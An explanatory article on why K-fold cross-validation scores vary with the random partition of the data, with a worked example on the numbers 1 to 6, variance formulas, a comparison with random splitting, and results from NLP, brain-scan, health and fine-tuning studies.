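# Internal variability of K-fold cross-validation and the comparison of closely matched models

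## What is random in a K-fold cross-validation score?

K-fold cross-validation is a standard method for estimating how well a predictive model will do on new data. A researcher splits a dataset at random into K parts, trains the model K times, each time testing it on a different part left out of training, and averages the K results. Because the split is random, the average is random too. Repeating the procedure with the same data, model and code but a different split will usually give a different number. This hardly matters when two models perform very differently, but published improvements are often small. Moss, Leslie and Rayson (2018), in *Using J-K-fold Cross Validation to Reduce Variance When Tuning NLP Models*, put the gains reported at one 2016 language-processing conference at under one percentage point of accuracy. With differences that small, the random split can determine which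 model scores higher.

### The procedure and the reason for it

The simplest way to score a model is on the data that trained it, and that score comes out too good, because training has already adjusted the model to those very observations. The usual remedy is to hold out part of the data, commonly a third, and test only on that. The held-out score is honest but wasteful. A third of the data never trains the model, which usually makes the model worse, and a smaller held-out part gives a less certain score, as Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, points out. Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out*, describe the hope behind K-fold cross-validation as greater accuracy than the held-out score without the loss of training examples. It works like this:

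1. Shuffle the n observations and deal them into K folds of equal size. One such assignment of all observations to folds is a partition.
2. Set the first fold aside and train on the other K−1.
3. Compute the average loss (or the accuracy) on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same with each remaining fold in turn, training from scratch every time.
5. Average the K fold scores.

With 1,000 observations and ten folds, cross-validation fits ten models, each trained on 900 observations and tested on the other 100. Each observation is used for testing once and for training nine times. The researcher normally trains the final model separately on all 1,000 observations, so it is not one of the ten. Cross-validation therefore scores the learning algorithm, meaning the procedure that turns training data into a fitted model.

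Testing on set-aside data dates back to at least 1931, when Larson, in a study in education, divided a sample at random and measured how far a correlation shrank between the half used to build the predictor and the half used to test it (Stone, 1974, *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*). Stone credits Mosteller and Tukey with the first clear general statement, in 1968, of leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out one observation at a time. Stone extended the method by using the same criterion to choose a predictor as well as to assess it. Seymour Geisser arrived at the idea independently and, according to Arlot and Celisse (2010), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, introduced the K-fold form in 1975 as an alternative that needs less computation, since leave-one-out needs a round of training for each of the n observations.

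The habit of using ten folds comes largely from Kohavi, who ran two classifiers, a decision-tree learner and naive Bayes, more than half a million times and recommended ten folds for choosing between models even when computing power allows more. Ten was still the most common choice among the papers at the 2016 conference that used K-fold cross-validation. Moss and colleagues counted 19 with ten folds, 14 with five and two with three. Most papers there used a single split, which is least reliable on small datasets. Such datasets remain common. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) found that more than half of the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 observations.

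### Six numbers and two folds

An example small enough to do by hand shows what the partition does. The data are the numbers 1 to 6. The model ignores everything except the average: it predicts the mean of its training data for every new observation. The loss is squared error, so lower is better, and K is 2. (O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, use the same model as the simplest case of their general theory.)

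Suppose the shuffle puts 1, 2 and 3 in one fold and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. Training on 4, 5 and 6 gives the prediction 5, and its squared errors on 1, 2 and 3 are 16, 9 and 4. Training on 1, 2 and 3 gives the prediction 2, and its squared errors on 4, 5 and 6 are 4, 9 and 16. The errors average 9.67 in each fold, so the cross-validation score is 9.67.

Now suppose the shuffle gives {1,3,6} and {2,4,5}. Training on 2, 4 and 5 gives the prediction 3.67, and the average squared error on 1, 3 and 6 is 4.33. Training on 1, 3 and 6 gives 3.33, and the average squared error on 2, 4 and 5 is 1.67. The score is 3.00, less than a third of the earlier one, even though the data, the model and the loss are the same.

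Six observations fall into two folds of three in only ten ways, so the complete list is short.

| Partition | Loss on left fold | Loss on right fold | Cross-validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} {4,5,6} | 9.67 | 9.67 | 9.67 |
| {1,2,4} {3,5,6} | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| {1,2,5} {3,4,6} | 5.67 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| {1,3,4} {2,5,6} | 4.33 | 5.67 | 5.00 |
| {1,2,6} {3,4,5} | 5.67 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| {1,3,5} {2,4,6} | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
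| {1,5,6} {2,3,4} | 5.67 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| {1,3,6} {2,4,5} | 4.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| {1,4,5} {2,3,6} | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| {1,4,6} {2,3,5} | 4.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 |

The ten scores average 4.67, with a standard deviation of 2.05. No single partition gives 4.67. Predicting 3.5 for all six numbers and testing on the same six gives a training-data score of 2.92, which is better than any of the ten.

### Internal variability

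Moss and colleagues define internal variability as the variation in the cross-validation score that comes from the random partitioning while the dataset stays fixed. In the example, it is the spread of 2.05 in the last column. Real datasets have too many partitions to list (the number of ways to split 1,000 observations into ten folds has nearly a thousand digits), so researchers estimate the spread by running the whole procedure many times with fresh shuffles.

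Moss and colleagues also warn that internal variability, the variation between separate runs of cross-validation, is distinct from the variation among the K fold scores within one run. Results tables usually report the variation among folds, as the standard deviation after the plus-minus sign, and readers can easily mistake it for how much the score would change if someone ran the experiment again.

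The table of ten partitions shows how badly that reading can fail. In four rows the two fold scores are identical, so an author would report a spread of zero, yet the scores in those rows are 9.67, 7.00, 3.67 and 3.00. The 9.67 is the worst score in the table. The partition {1,3,6} {2,4,5} has one of the lowest scores, but its fold scores differ by a factor of 2.6.

Kohavi gives an example using Fisher's iris dataset, which has 50 flowers from each of three species. A classifier that always predicts the most common species in its training data should be right about a third of the time on new flowers. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, removing a flower leaves its species with 49 examples against 50 for each of the others, so the classifier predicts one of the other two and is always wrong. Its accuracy is 0% in all 150 folds, so the standard deviation across folds is also 0%, which Kohavi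 calls an "unjustified assurance" that the estimate is stable.

The fold scores are not independent, so using them to estimate the uncertainty of the averaged score requires care. The models behind them share most of their training data, and each observation is used for testing in one round and for training in the others. Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, found that variance estimates that ignore these overlaps can be far too small.

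### Four reasons a score misses the truth

The partition is only one source of error in a cross-validation score, and identifying the others requires specifying what the score is meant to estimate. *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation* (Vanwinckelen and Blockeel, 2012) distinguishes two candidates. One is the accuracy of the particular model trained on the available data, which matters most to someone about to deploy it. The other is the average accuracy of the models that the learning algorithm would produce from all possible datasets of the same size. As Eve and colleagues argue, research that compares methods is concerned with the average, and a cross-validation score can be wrong as an estimate of it in four ways.

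The partition is the source of randomness already described. Anyone with the data and enough computing time can observe its effect on the score, since each new shuffle requires only K more rounds of training.

The dataset is a draw from a larger population, and another draw would have given another score. If the last of the six numbers had been 9 instead of 6, the average over all ten partitions would have been 10.67 instead of 4.67. The sampling variance is the variance, across datasets, of the score averaged over all partitions. O'Connell and Speiser separate it from the variance due to splitting, which they call split noise, and the two add up to the total variance of the score. Reshuffling a single dataset shows how the score varies between partitions, but not how it would vary with new data.

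Training may also be random. A neural network starts from random weights, and a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) grows each tree on a random sample of the data. This is seed noise. The mean of three numbers has none, but many modern models would get a different score on a rerun even with the partition held fixed. Papers differ in whether they count seed noise as part of internal variability. O'Connell and Speiser hold the seeds fixed or average over them, so their variance covers only data and splits. Moss and colleagues include a random forest's sampling, arguing that it depends on how the data are partitioned and so cannot be held fixed from one partition to the next. They likewise treat the random fifth of the training data used to decide when to stop training a neural network as part of the partitioning. Measured spreads for such models therefore mix seed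 noise with the effect of the partition, and figures from different papers may not be comparable.

The remaining error is a bias, which shifts the score in a consistent direction. Each of the K models trains on fewer than n observations, and a model trained on less data is usually a little worse. Arlot and Celisse show that the expected score depends only on the size of the training sets, so the bias is the gap between the algorithm's expected loss at that size and at n. If the model predicts the training mean and the population has variance σ², its expected squared error on a new observation is σ²(1 + 1/m), where m is the number of training observations. That is 1.33σ² for the three training observations in the example and 1.17σ² for all six, so two-fold cross-validation overstates the loss by 14% on average. With 1,000 observations and ten folds, the bias for the same model would be about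 0.01%.

More complicated models lose more from having less data. In Kohavi's experiments, accuracy estimates were clearly too low with two and five folds, reasonably good with ten and almost unbiased with twenty. Training on less data usually lowers accuracy, but Arlot and Celisse note that some algorithms, such as classification by the single nearest neighbour, do not always improve with more data. Stone thought the bias of leave-one-out, which trains each model on all but one observation, might be a small drawback in exchange for a more realistic score.

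### Repeating, resampling and stratifying

Leave-one-out also has no internal variability if training is deterministic, because there is only one way to divide n observations into n folds. On the numbers 1 to 6 it always gives 4.20. It requires n rounds of training and has weaknesses of its own, as the iris example shows. Three other modifications of the basic procedure are widely used.

Repeated cross-validation, or J-K-fold cross-validation, runs the K-fold procedure J times on the same data, each time with a new random partition, and averages the J scores. For the six numbers, the average would approach 4.67 as J grows. Kohavi calls the average over every possible choice of test fold "complete cross-validation", and a single K-fold run estimates it from one partition.

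Random train-test splitting, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, or ShuffleSplit in the scikit-learn library, draws each split independently of the others. A researcher can fix the test share at, say, 20% and draw as many splits as computing time allows, whereas K-fold cross-validation ties the number of splits to the size of the test part. But some observations may land in the test part several times and others never, so they do not count equally towards the score.

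Stratification gives each fold the same class proportions as the whole dataset. Without it, a class that is over-represented in the training part must be under-represented in the test part. Kohavi drew 500 ordinary splits of the iris data, with two thirds for training and one third for testing. A classifier that always predicts the most common species in the training part scored 21.68% on average, compared with the expected 33.3%. In his larger experiments, stratified folds gave slightly lower variance than ordinary ones, and less bias. However, stratification balances only the class labels. Moss and colleagues drew their 1,000 film reviews from a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the scores still varied between partitions by more than the gains that researchers in the field were reporting.

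## Why does the score change when the same data are split differently?

Each observation affects a K-fold score once as test data and K−1 times as training data for models tested on other observations. An outlier produces a large loss when it is in the test fold and distorts the models it helps to fit.

If one observation among 1,000 is very hard to predict, the score usually depends little on which fold it lands in. With ten folds, the fold that contains it will have a worse score, and the other nine models will train on it. Another shuffle may put it in a different fold, but the average over the ten folds hardly changes.

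O'Connell and Speiser make this precise by giving every observation two weights. The testing weight is its share of all the tests, and the training weight is its share of all the training. With 1,000 observations and ten folds, the testing weight is 1/1,000. Each observation makes up 1/900 of nine of the ten training sets, so its training weight is 9/10 × 1/900, which is also 1/1,000. With equal folds, both weights are 1/n for every observation and every partition. Whatever an observation contributes on its own therefore has the same weight in the score however the data are split, and it cancels when two partitions are compared.

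The effects that remain involve two or more observations jointly. In the dataset of the numbers 1 to 6 with two folds, consider 5 and 6. If they are in different folds, 6 helps to train the model that tests 5 and pulls its prediction upwards, towards the right answer, and 5 does the same for 6. If they share a fold, the model that tests them has seen neither. The number of tests and training rounds for each observation is the same in both cases, but the combinations differ:

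| Rounds (out of K) in which | The two share a fold | The two are in different folds |
|---|---|---|
| one trains the model that tests the other | 0 | 2 |
| both train | K−1 | K−2 |
| both are in the test fold | 1 | 0 |

Shuffling the data again changes which pairs of data points share a fold, and most internal variability comes from that change. The partition {1,2,3} {4,5,6} had the worst score of the ten because it puts similar numbers in the same fold, so each model trains only on numbers unlike the ones it must predict.

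### The mean predictor worked out in full

For a model that predicts the mean of its training data and is scored by squared error, an exact formula gives the effect of the partition. Let Ȳ be the mean of all n observations, eᵢ the deviation of observation i from Ȳ, and dₖ the deviation of fold k's mean from Ȳ.

1. The deviations of all n observations sum to zero. If the test fold lies dₖ above the overall mean, the training data must lie below it. There are K−1 times as many training observations, so their mean, which is the prediction, is Ȳ − dₖ/(K−1).
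2. The squared error on test observation i is therefore (eᵢ + dₖ/(K−1))², which expands to eᵢ² + 2eᵢdₖ/(K−1) + dₖ²/(K−1)².
3. Averaging over the fold replaces eᵢ in the middle term by its fold average, which is dₖ. The last two terms become 2dₖ²/(K−1) + dₖ²/(K−1)², or dₖ² × (2K−1)/(K−1)².
4. Averaging over the K folds turns the eᵢ² terms into the average squared deviation of the whole dataset, s².

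The result is

score = s² + (2K−1)/(K−1)² × D,

where D is the average of the K squared deviations dₖ². The first term, s², is the variance of the data (dividing by n), and no partition can change it. The whole effect of the split is in D, which measures how far the fold means lie from the overall mean.

For the numbers 1 to 6, s² is 2.92, and with two folds the multiplier is 3. The partition {1,2,3} {4,5,6} has fold means of 2 and 5, each 1.5 away from the overall mean of 3.5, so D is 2.25 and the score is 2.92 + 6.75 = 9.67. The partition {1,3,6} {2,4,5} has fold means of 3.33 and 3.67, so D is 0.028 and the score is 3.00. Both scores match the direct calculation. D cannot be negative, which is why no partition scored below 2.92, the loss of a model tested on its own training data.

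Expanding the squares in D shows the role of the pairs:

D = (K/n²) × (sum of all eᵢ² + 2 × sum of eᵢeⱼ over pairs that share a fold).

Only the last sum depends on the partition. A product eᵢeⱼ is positive when both observations lie on the same side of the mean and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The products sum to 11.5 for the partition {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and to −8.5 for {1,3,6}, {2,4,5}.

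The score averaged over all possible partitions is S²(1 + 1/m), where S² is the sample variance (dividing by n−1) and m is the number of training observations in each round. For the six numbers, the average of the ten scores is 3.5 × 4/3 = 4.67. The model's expected loss is σ²(1 + 1/m), which has the unknown σ² in place of S². The averaged score therefore differs from the expected loss only because S² differs from σ², and that difference comes from the draw of the data.

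The spread over partitions follows from the spread of D. For normal data, nD/σ² has approximately a chi-squared distribution with K−1 degrees of freedom, whose variance is 2(K−1). The variance of D is then 2(K−1)σ⁴/n². Multiplying by the square of (2K−1)/(K−1)² gives

variance over partitions ≈ 2σ⁴(2K−1)² / ((K−1)³n²).

The general theory of O'Connell and Speiser gives the same expression multiplied by (n−K)/(n−1). With this factor, the expression is the exact average over datasets, and it does not require normal data. The factor is zero when K equals n, as it should be, because leave-one-out has only one partition. The formula is a fair guide even with six observations. Setting σ² to 3.5 gives a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with the actual 2.05.

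The table applies these formulas to 100 observations from a normal distribution with σ = 1. The sampling standard deviation is the spread of S²(1 + 1/m) from one dataset to another.

| Folds | Multiplier of D | Standard deviation over partitions | Sampling standard deviation | Partition's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.042 | 0.145 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.016 | 0.144 | 1% |
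| 10 | 0.23 | 0.010 | 0.144 | 0.4% |

The expected score is close to 1 in each row. With ten folds, reshuffling the same data typically changes the score by about 1%, whereas drawing a new sample of 100 observations would change it by about 14%.

### The variance of the score in two parts

The same separation holds for other learning algorithms. For J-K-fold cross-validation, O'Connell and Speiser write the variance of the score as

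total variance = sampling variance + (internal variability of one partition) / J.

Internal variability here is a variance averaged over the datasets the population could produce, so a particular dataset may have more or less of it.

The formula follows from the law of total variance. For a fixed dataset, the J runs are independent draws of the same random quantity, so averaging them divides their variance by J. Their expected value, the average over all possible partitions, depends only on the dataset, and its variance across datasets is the sampling variance. This first term does not depend on J, so no number of repetitions can bring the total variance below it.

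The theory behind the formula rests on the following conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one population.
- The splits do not depend on the data. Ordinary stratification breaks this condition for a score such as accuracy, because it uses the class labels to form the folds.
- K divides n, so that all training sets have the same size.
- The order of the training observations does not affect the fitted model, and the variance leaves out seed noise.
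- The loss has a finite variance and is an average over single observations. Measures that compare pairs of observations, such as the area under the ROC curve, need a separate version of the theory.

These conditions make the two-part formula exact at any sample size, but they do not fix the size of either part. To find the sizes, O'Connell and Speiser use a decomposition that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. It separates the score into what each observation contributes alone, what each pair adds beyond its two members, what each group of three adds beyond its pairs, and so on. These components are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add up. For K-fold cross-validation the decomposition begins

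score = expected score + (1/n) × sum of (aᵢ + bᵢ) + effects of pairs and larger groups.

The testing influence aᵢ is the expected loss on observation i, averaged over possible training sets, minus the overall expected loss. The training influence bᵢ is m times the change in the model's expected loss on new data when observation i is included in the training data. For the mean predictor, aᵢ is the observation's squared distance from the population mean, minus σ², and bᵢ is only aᵢ/m. Both influences have weight 1/n, so the sum over single observations is the same for every partition, which is the cancellation described above.

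A rough count shows how the two parts scale with n. There are n single-observation terms, each with a weight of 1/n, so their total variance is about n × 1/n² = 1/n. There are about n²/2 pairs, and in a well-behaved learner each pair has a weight of about 1/n², so their total variance is about n² × 1/n⁴ = 1/n². All of the single-observation variance belongs to the sampling variance. Internal variability consists of the part of the pair effects, and of the smaller effects of larger groups, that changes from one partition to the next. To this order of accuracy,

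total variance ≈ V/n + A/n² + G(K)/(Jn²),

where V is the variance of aᵢ + bᵢ, and A and G(K) depend on the learner, the loss and the population. The first two terms are the sampling variance. With ten times as much data, the sampling variance falls by a factor of about ten and internal variability by a factor of about a hundred.

The coefficient G(K) combines two kinds of pair effect: one observation helping to train the model that tests the other, and both training the same model. For the mean predictor it is

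G(K) = σ⁴ × (8/(K−1) + 8/(K−1)² + 2/(K−1)³),

which equals 2σ⁴(2K−1)²/(K−1)³, as in the direct derivation. The first term comes from pairs in which one observation trains for the other, the last from pairs that train together, and the middle one from the covariance between the two effects. O'Connell and Speiser show that this covariance can have the opposite sign for other learners.

"Well-behaved" here means roughly that replacing one of the m training observations changes the loss on a test observation by about 1/m, and that the joint effect of replacing two is about 1/m². An ordinary regression with a fixed number of coefficients meets this condition, because each observation has a small influence on every prediction. Under the weaker condition that the joint effects account for less than order 1/n of the variance, internal variability is still negligible next to the sampling variance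 in large samples, but it may not fall as fast as 1/n².

The same analysis casts doubt on the common claim that more folds make the cross-validation score noisier because the training sets overlap more. The overlap makes the losses on different test observations correlated, but across a whole K-fold run these correlations add the same leading amount to the variance for every K, because each observation's training weight is 1/n whatever the number of folds. The leading term can still depend on K if the model fitted to a large sample also depends on K, as happens when researchers set a ridge regression penalty from the full sample size and then apply it to the smaller training sets.

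O'Connell and Speiser checked the identity using the mean predictor, for which it is exact, and 24 observations from a skewed distribution. Across 200,000 simulated datasets, the measured variance was between 0.998 and 1.013 times the predicted variance for each of seven ways of splitting the data. Their simulations with a more complicated model at three sample sizes also agreed closely with the theory.

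A separate experiment tested the claim about pairs more directly, using 25 observations and six repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. In one version the six partitions were random. In the other they were balanced, meaning that every pair of observations shared a fold exactly once. If the partition affects the mean predictor's score only through which pairs share a fold, the balanced version should have no internal variability. It had none beyond rounding error, while the random version had a variance of 6.07 × 10⁻⁵, close to the predicted 6.25 × 10⁻⁵. The balanced design is mainly of theoretical interest, because exact balance takes at least K(n−1)/(K−1) model fits, more than leave-one-out.

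### Random train-test splitting has no such cancellation

Random train-test splitting tests some observations more often than others. *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator* (Yousef, 2019) therefore has to include an indicator of whether a given split tests a given observation in its formal definition of the score. Repeated K-fold cross-validation does not need this indicator.

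Random splits can test some observations much more often than others. Ten random splits that each hold out 10% of the data for testing require ten model fits, as ten-fold cross-validation does, and test each observation once on average. But the number of tests per observation follows a binomial distribution, so about 35% of the observations are never tested and about 26% are tested more than once. A hard observation might count three times in one set of splits and not at all in the next, so its own contribution no longer cancels between the two scores.

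For S random splits with a share p of the data for training and q = 1−p for testing, the leading part of the split noise is

(1/(nS)) × ((p/q) × var(a) + (q/p) × var(b) − 2 × cov(a,b)),

where a and b are the testing and training influences. With a fixed number of splits this is of order 1/n, the same order as the sampling variance. More data will therefore not make the split noise negligible by comparison, whereas with K-fold cross-validation it does.

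For the mean predictor with 100 normal observations and σ = 1, the variance of a is 2 and the terms involving b are tiny. Ten random 90/10 splits then have a split variance of about 9 × 2/(100 × 10) = 0.018, or a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.010 for one ten-fold run. The choice of random splits matters almost as much as the choice of dataset, which contributed a standard deviation of 0.14. The split variance falls as 1/S, so matching a single ten-fold run, which needs ten model fits, would take roughly 2,000 random splits.

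With 10,000 observations, the standard deviation due to splitting is 0.013 for ten random splits and 0.0001 for ten folds, compared with a sampling standard deviation of 0.014. The smoother O'Connell and Speiser simulated, which predicts a weighted average of nearby outcomes, shows a similar gap. With 250 observations and squared error, the variance due to splitting was more than 200 times as large for ten random 90/10 splits as for one ten-fold run.

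The variance for random splits also has two parts, as Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2003. In the version that Eve and colleagues give, the variance of the average over S independent splits is

τ + (v − τ)/S,

where v is the variance of the score from a single split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two different splits. It holds for any learner and any loss, because it needs only that all splits have the same variance and all pairs of splits the same covariance. The covariance τ is the sampling variance: two independent random splits have only the dataset in common. In the example with 100 observations, v is about 0.20 and τ about 0.02. Both methods approach the same floor if the training size is the same, but a single K-fold run starts much closer to it.

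### When a prediction rests on a few training observations

The fast decline of internal variability depends on each pair of observations having only a small joint effect. One-nearest-neighbour regression violates this condition. It predicts the outcome for a new observation by copying the outcome of the most similar training observation, so each prediction depends on a single data point, however large the dataset.

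Suppose each outcome is a smooth function of the input plus random noise εᵢ with variance σ². In one-nearest-neighbour regression, the squared error on observation i includes the product −2εᵢεⱼ, where j is its nearest neighbour in the training data. This product lowers the error when the two noise terms have the same sign and raises it when they have opposite signs. The mean predictor has such products for about n²/2 pairs, each with a weight of about 1/n², whereas one-nearest-neighbour regression has them for about n pairs, each with a weight of about 2/n. O'Connell and Speiser prove that the joint effects in one-nearest-neighbour regression have a variance of at least 4σ⁴/n, which is the same order as that of the single-observation effects.

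The partition affects the score because it determines which neighbours are available. With ten folds, an observation shares a fold with its nearest neighbour about one time in ten. The model tested on that observation must then copy the next-nearest one, which has different noise. Each shuffle does this to a different tenth of the data, so about n/10 terms change. Each has a weight of about 1/n, which again gives a variance of order 1/n. Internal variability then falls no faster than the sampling variance, so collecting more data does not make the choice of partition relatively less important.

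In simulations of five-fold cross-validation of one-nearest-neighbour regression, products of noises accounted for about 40% of the score's total variance at 250, 1,000 and 4,000 observations. In the experiment with 25 observations, the internal variability left after six random repetitions was 2.8% of the sampling variance. This corresponds to about 17% for a single partition, compared with about 4% for the mean predictor. Balancing the pairs removed six sevenths of the nearest-neighbour internal variability. The rest remained because the nearest available neighbour can depend on the fold assignments of three or more observations.

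The two-part formula remains exact for one-nearest-neighbour regression, but the 1/n² rate fails. O'Connell and Speiser prove this failure only for that method. Other learners that base a prediction on very few training observations, such as a decision tree grown until each leaf holds only one or two, plausibly behave similarly, but the theorem does not establish a rate for them.

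## How far do scores move in practice?

Exact formulas for internal variability exist for a mean predictor, but researchers have to measure it by experiment for the more complicated models in published comparisons. Moss and colleagues did this for four language-processing tasks, using 1,000 random partitions for three of them and 100 for the fourth, which involved a neural network.

### Four language-processing tasks

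For the first task, the researchers drew 1,000 reviews from a collection of 50,000 IMDB film reviews and used the same 1,000 throughout. A random forest of 100 trees classified each review as positive or negative from its words. The researchers tried 50 values, between 0.01 and 0.50, for the share of word features the forest may consider at a time. For each partition, they cross-validated all 50 values and recorded the accuracy of the best one. The standard deviation of those accuracies measures the internal variability of the tuned model's score.

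The other three tasks used the same procedure with different models. A logistic regression labelled the part of speech of 10,000 words from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest margin it can, sorted 334 Reuters news items into stories about corn and stories about wheat. An LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time, classified 6,248 tweets as positive, negative or neutral about a named target.

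The table gives the standard deviation of the ten-fold score for each task. The last two columns are calculated from it and show the equivalent number of correct answers and the chance that two runs on different partitions differ by more than one point, assuming the scores are roughly normal.

| Task and model | Observations | Standard deviation (points) | In correct answers | Chance of a gap above 1 point |
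|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random forest | 1,000 | 0.550 | 5.5 | 20% |
| Parts of speech, logistic regression | 10,000 | 0.092 | 9 | practically 0 |
| News items, support vector machine | 334 | 0.807 | 2.7 | 38% |
| Tweets, LSTM | 6,248 | 0.293 | 18 | 2% |

Rerunning the news-item experiment with a new shuffle would move the score by more than one point in over a third of cases, and the gains reported in the 2016 conference papers were smaller than one point. The partition hardly matters on the part-of-speech task, where even a half-point gain would be almost four times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. Each of the 334 news items counts for 0.3 points, so a net change of two or three correct answers is enough to produce the largest spread in the table.

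For these figures, the researchers retuned the model on each partition, so the winning setting could differ from run to run. A model with fixed settings might have a somewhat larger or smaller spread. The spread also depends on what the researchers tune. The LSTM's standard deviation was 0.293 when they tuned the width of the network, and 0.365 when they fixed the width and tuned the regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights).

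Internal variability is also only part of the uncertainty in a score. The random forest classified about 72% of film reviews correctly. The number of correct classifications a model with that accuracy makes on 1,000 independent reviews follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000), or 1.4 points. That is about two and a half times the standard deviation of 0.550 points due to the partition. Adding the two variances gives a total standard deviation of 1.5 points, so removing the partition's effect would only reduce it to 1.4. The binomial figure roughly approximates the sampling variance, since it leaves out the effect of training on different reviews.

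On this estimate, the partition accounts for about 13% of the variance, compared with 0.4% for the mean predictor with ten folds and 100 observations. Some of the difference may come from the forest's own randomness and the repeated tuning.

### Laboratories that share a dataset

The same problem arises whenever two groups analyse one public dataset. In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) consider two laboratories that test the same hypothesis on the same data with the same method. The laboratories still get slightly or substantially different accuracies because they assign the observations to folds differently.

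One simulation study used a linear support vector machine with ten-fold cross-validation. It drew one sample from two overlapping groups and reassigned the observations to folds 100 times, treating each reassignment as a separate laboratory. It also simulated laboratories that each collected their own sample. With 20 observations and a true accuracy of about 90%, roughly half of these independent laboratories obtained accuracies above 95% and the other half around 85%.

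The laboratories that shared a sample agreed more closely, but in small samples their results clustered around a value that could be far from the true accuracy. Sampling variance causes this, because all their results reflect the peculiarities of the same few observations. Close agreement between groups that reanalyse one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

Gorriz and colleagues then used real brain-scan measurements from 400 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, divided equally among healthy people, people with stable mild cognitive impairment, people whose impairment later progressed to Alzheimer's disease, and people who already had the disease. They formed three two-way classification problems from these groups and ran cross-validation 1,000 times on each. Mean accuracy again varied with the folds. They argue that studies in the field usually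 report one set of folds, so two analyses of the same data can support contradictory conclusions.

### Health studies with few participants

Medical datasets often hold thousands of measurements from only a few dozen people, and the number of people limits how stable the cross-validation score can be. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, examined two public datasets of this kind. Depresjon contains wrist-movement recordings from 23 patients with depression and 32 controls. StudentLife contains smartphone data from students during one term. At the end of the term, 38 of them had a usable score on a depression questionnaire, and seven of those scored high enough to count as positive cases.

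Alve divided the recordings into seven-day windows and assigned whole participants to five folds, so nobody's data appeared in both the training and test sets. Each participant's score was the average of the model's predictions over all their windows. Alve measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive participant a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Alve then changed the random seed that assigns participants to folds and reran the whole procedure.

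| | Depresjon | StudentLife |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (positive cases) | 55 (23) | 38 (7) |
| Fold seeds | 23 | 6 |
| Median AUROC over seeds | 0.909 | 0.712 |
| Range, highest minus lowest | 0.095 | 0.194 |
| AUROC in the main analysis | 0.928 | 0.636 |
| 95% interval in the main analysis | 0.851 to 0.980 | 0.388 to 0.858 |

Alve describes the StudentLife range as roughly twice as wide as the Depresjon range. The difference in spread is probably larger, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs, and Depresjon had 23 runs while StudentLife had six. For normally distributed scores, the range averages about 3.9 standard deviations for 23 values and about 2.5 for six. The ranges then correspond to standard deviations of about 0.025 for Depresjon and 0.077 for StudentLife, a ratio of three.

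There are only seven positive cases, so the AUROC would fall by about 0.14 (1/7) if one of those students dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The six seeds produced AUROCs from about 0.62 to 0.82, a range wide enough to change a reader's judgment of the model. The result in the main analysis, 0.636, is near the lower end.

In a further analysis, Alve let the procedure choose among eight candidate pipelines, which used logistic regression, random forests or gradient-boosted trees, based only on data from the training participants. On StudentLife, it chose three different pipelines across the six seeds.

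Alve warns that 23 and 6 seeds are too few to estimate the spread precisely and would prefer 50 to 100. The intervals in the last row of the table come from resampling the participants and show the uncertainty that remains when the folds stay the same. The StudentLife interval is 0.47 wide, more than twice the range of scores across fold seeds.

Scores moved less in two studies of brain-wave recordings (EEG). *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms* reports five runs of five-fold cross-validation on a group with only 29 positive participants. The AUROC of single folds ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, but the five runs averaged 0.80, 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The single folds had a standard deviation of 0.05, which would imply about 0.022 for an average of five independent folds. The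 observed 0.011 fits the cancellation that K-fold cross-validation produces, though five runs are too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

The other study, *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), repeated its analysis with five seeds that changed which participants went into which fold. For one network and task, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) was 82.2% with one seed and 85.4% with another. Under nested cross-validation, which tunes the model inside each training part, the median was 75.9% with one seed and 80.5% with another. The researchers concluded that the choice of seed could not overturn their findings, because the validation methods they were comparing differed by much more. This is reasonable for large differences, but a shift of three to five points would obscure the one-point improvements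 that are common elsewhere.

### Fine-tuned language models

Much recent work fine-tunes a large pretrained language model, meaning that it continues training the model on a smaller labelled dataset. Repeating cross-validation takes a lot of compute for such models, and studies tend to use few random seeds. In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) fine-tuned several models to recognise politicians' evasive answers, using one English and one Romanian dataset of roughly 3,500 question-and-answer pairs each. For the English data they used RoBERTa-large, a language model with under 400 million parameters, and trained each version of their system with three random seeds. They scored every version on the same test set, so the spread across seeds shows how much the trained models vary and is only indirect evidence about cross-validation scores.

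The measure was macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The finished English system averages the predictions of seven models, one from each round of seven-fold cross-validation. Over the three seeds, the standard deviation of its macro-F1 was 0.009 for judging how clear an answer is and 0.013 for naming the type of evasion. Before the researchers added the averaging, the standard deviations were 0.017 and 0.016.

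Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

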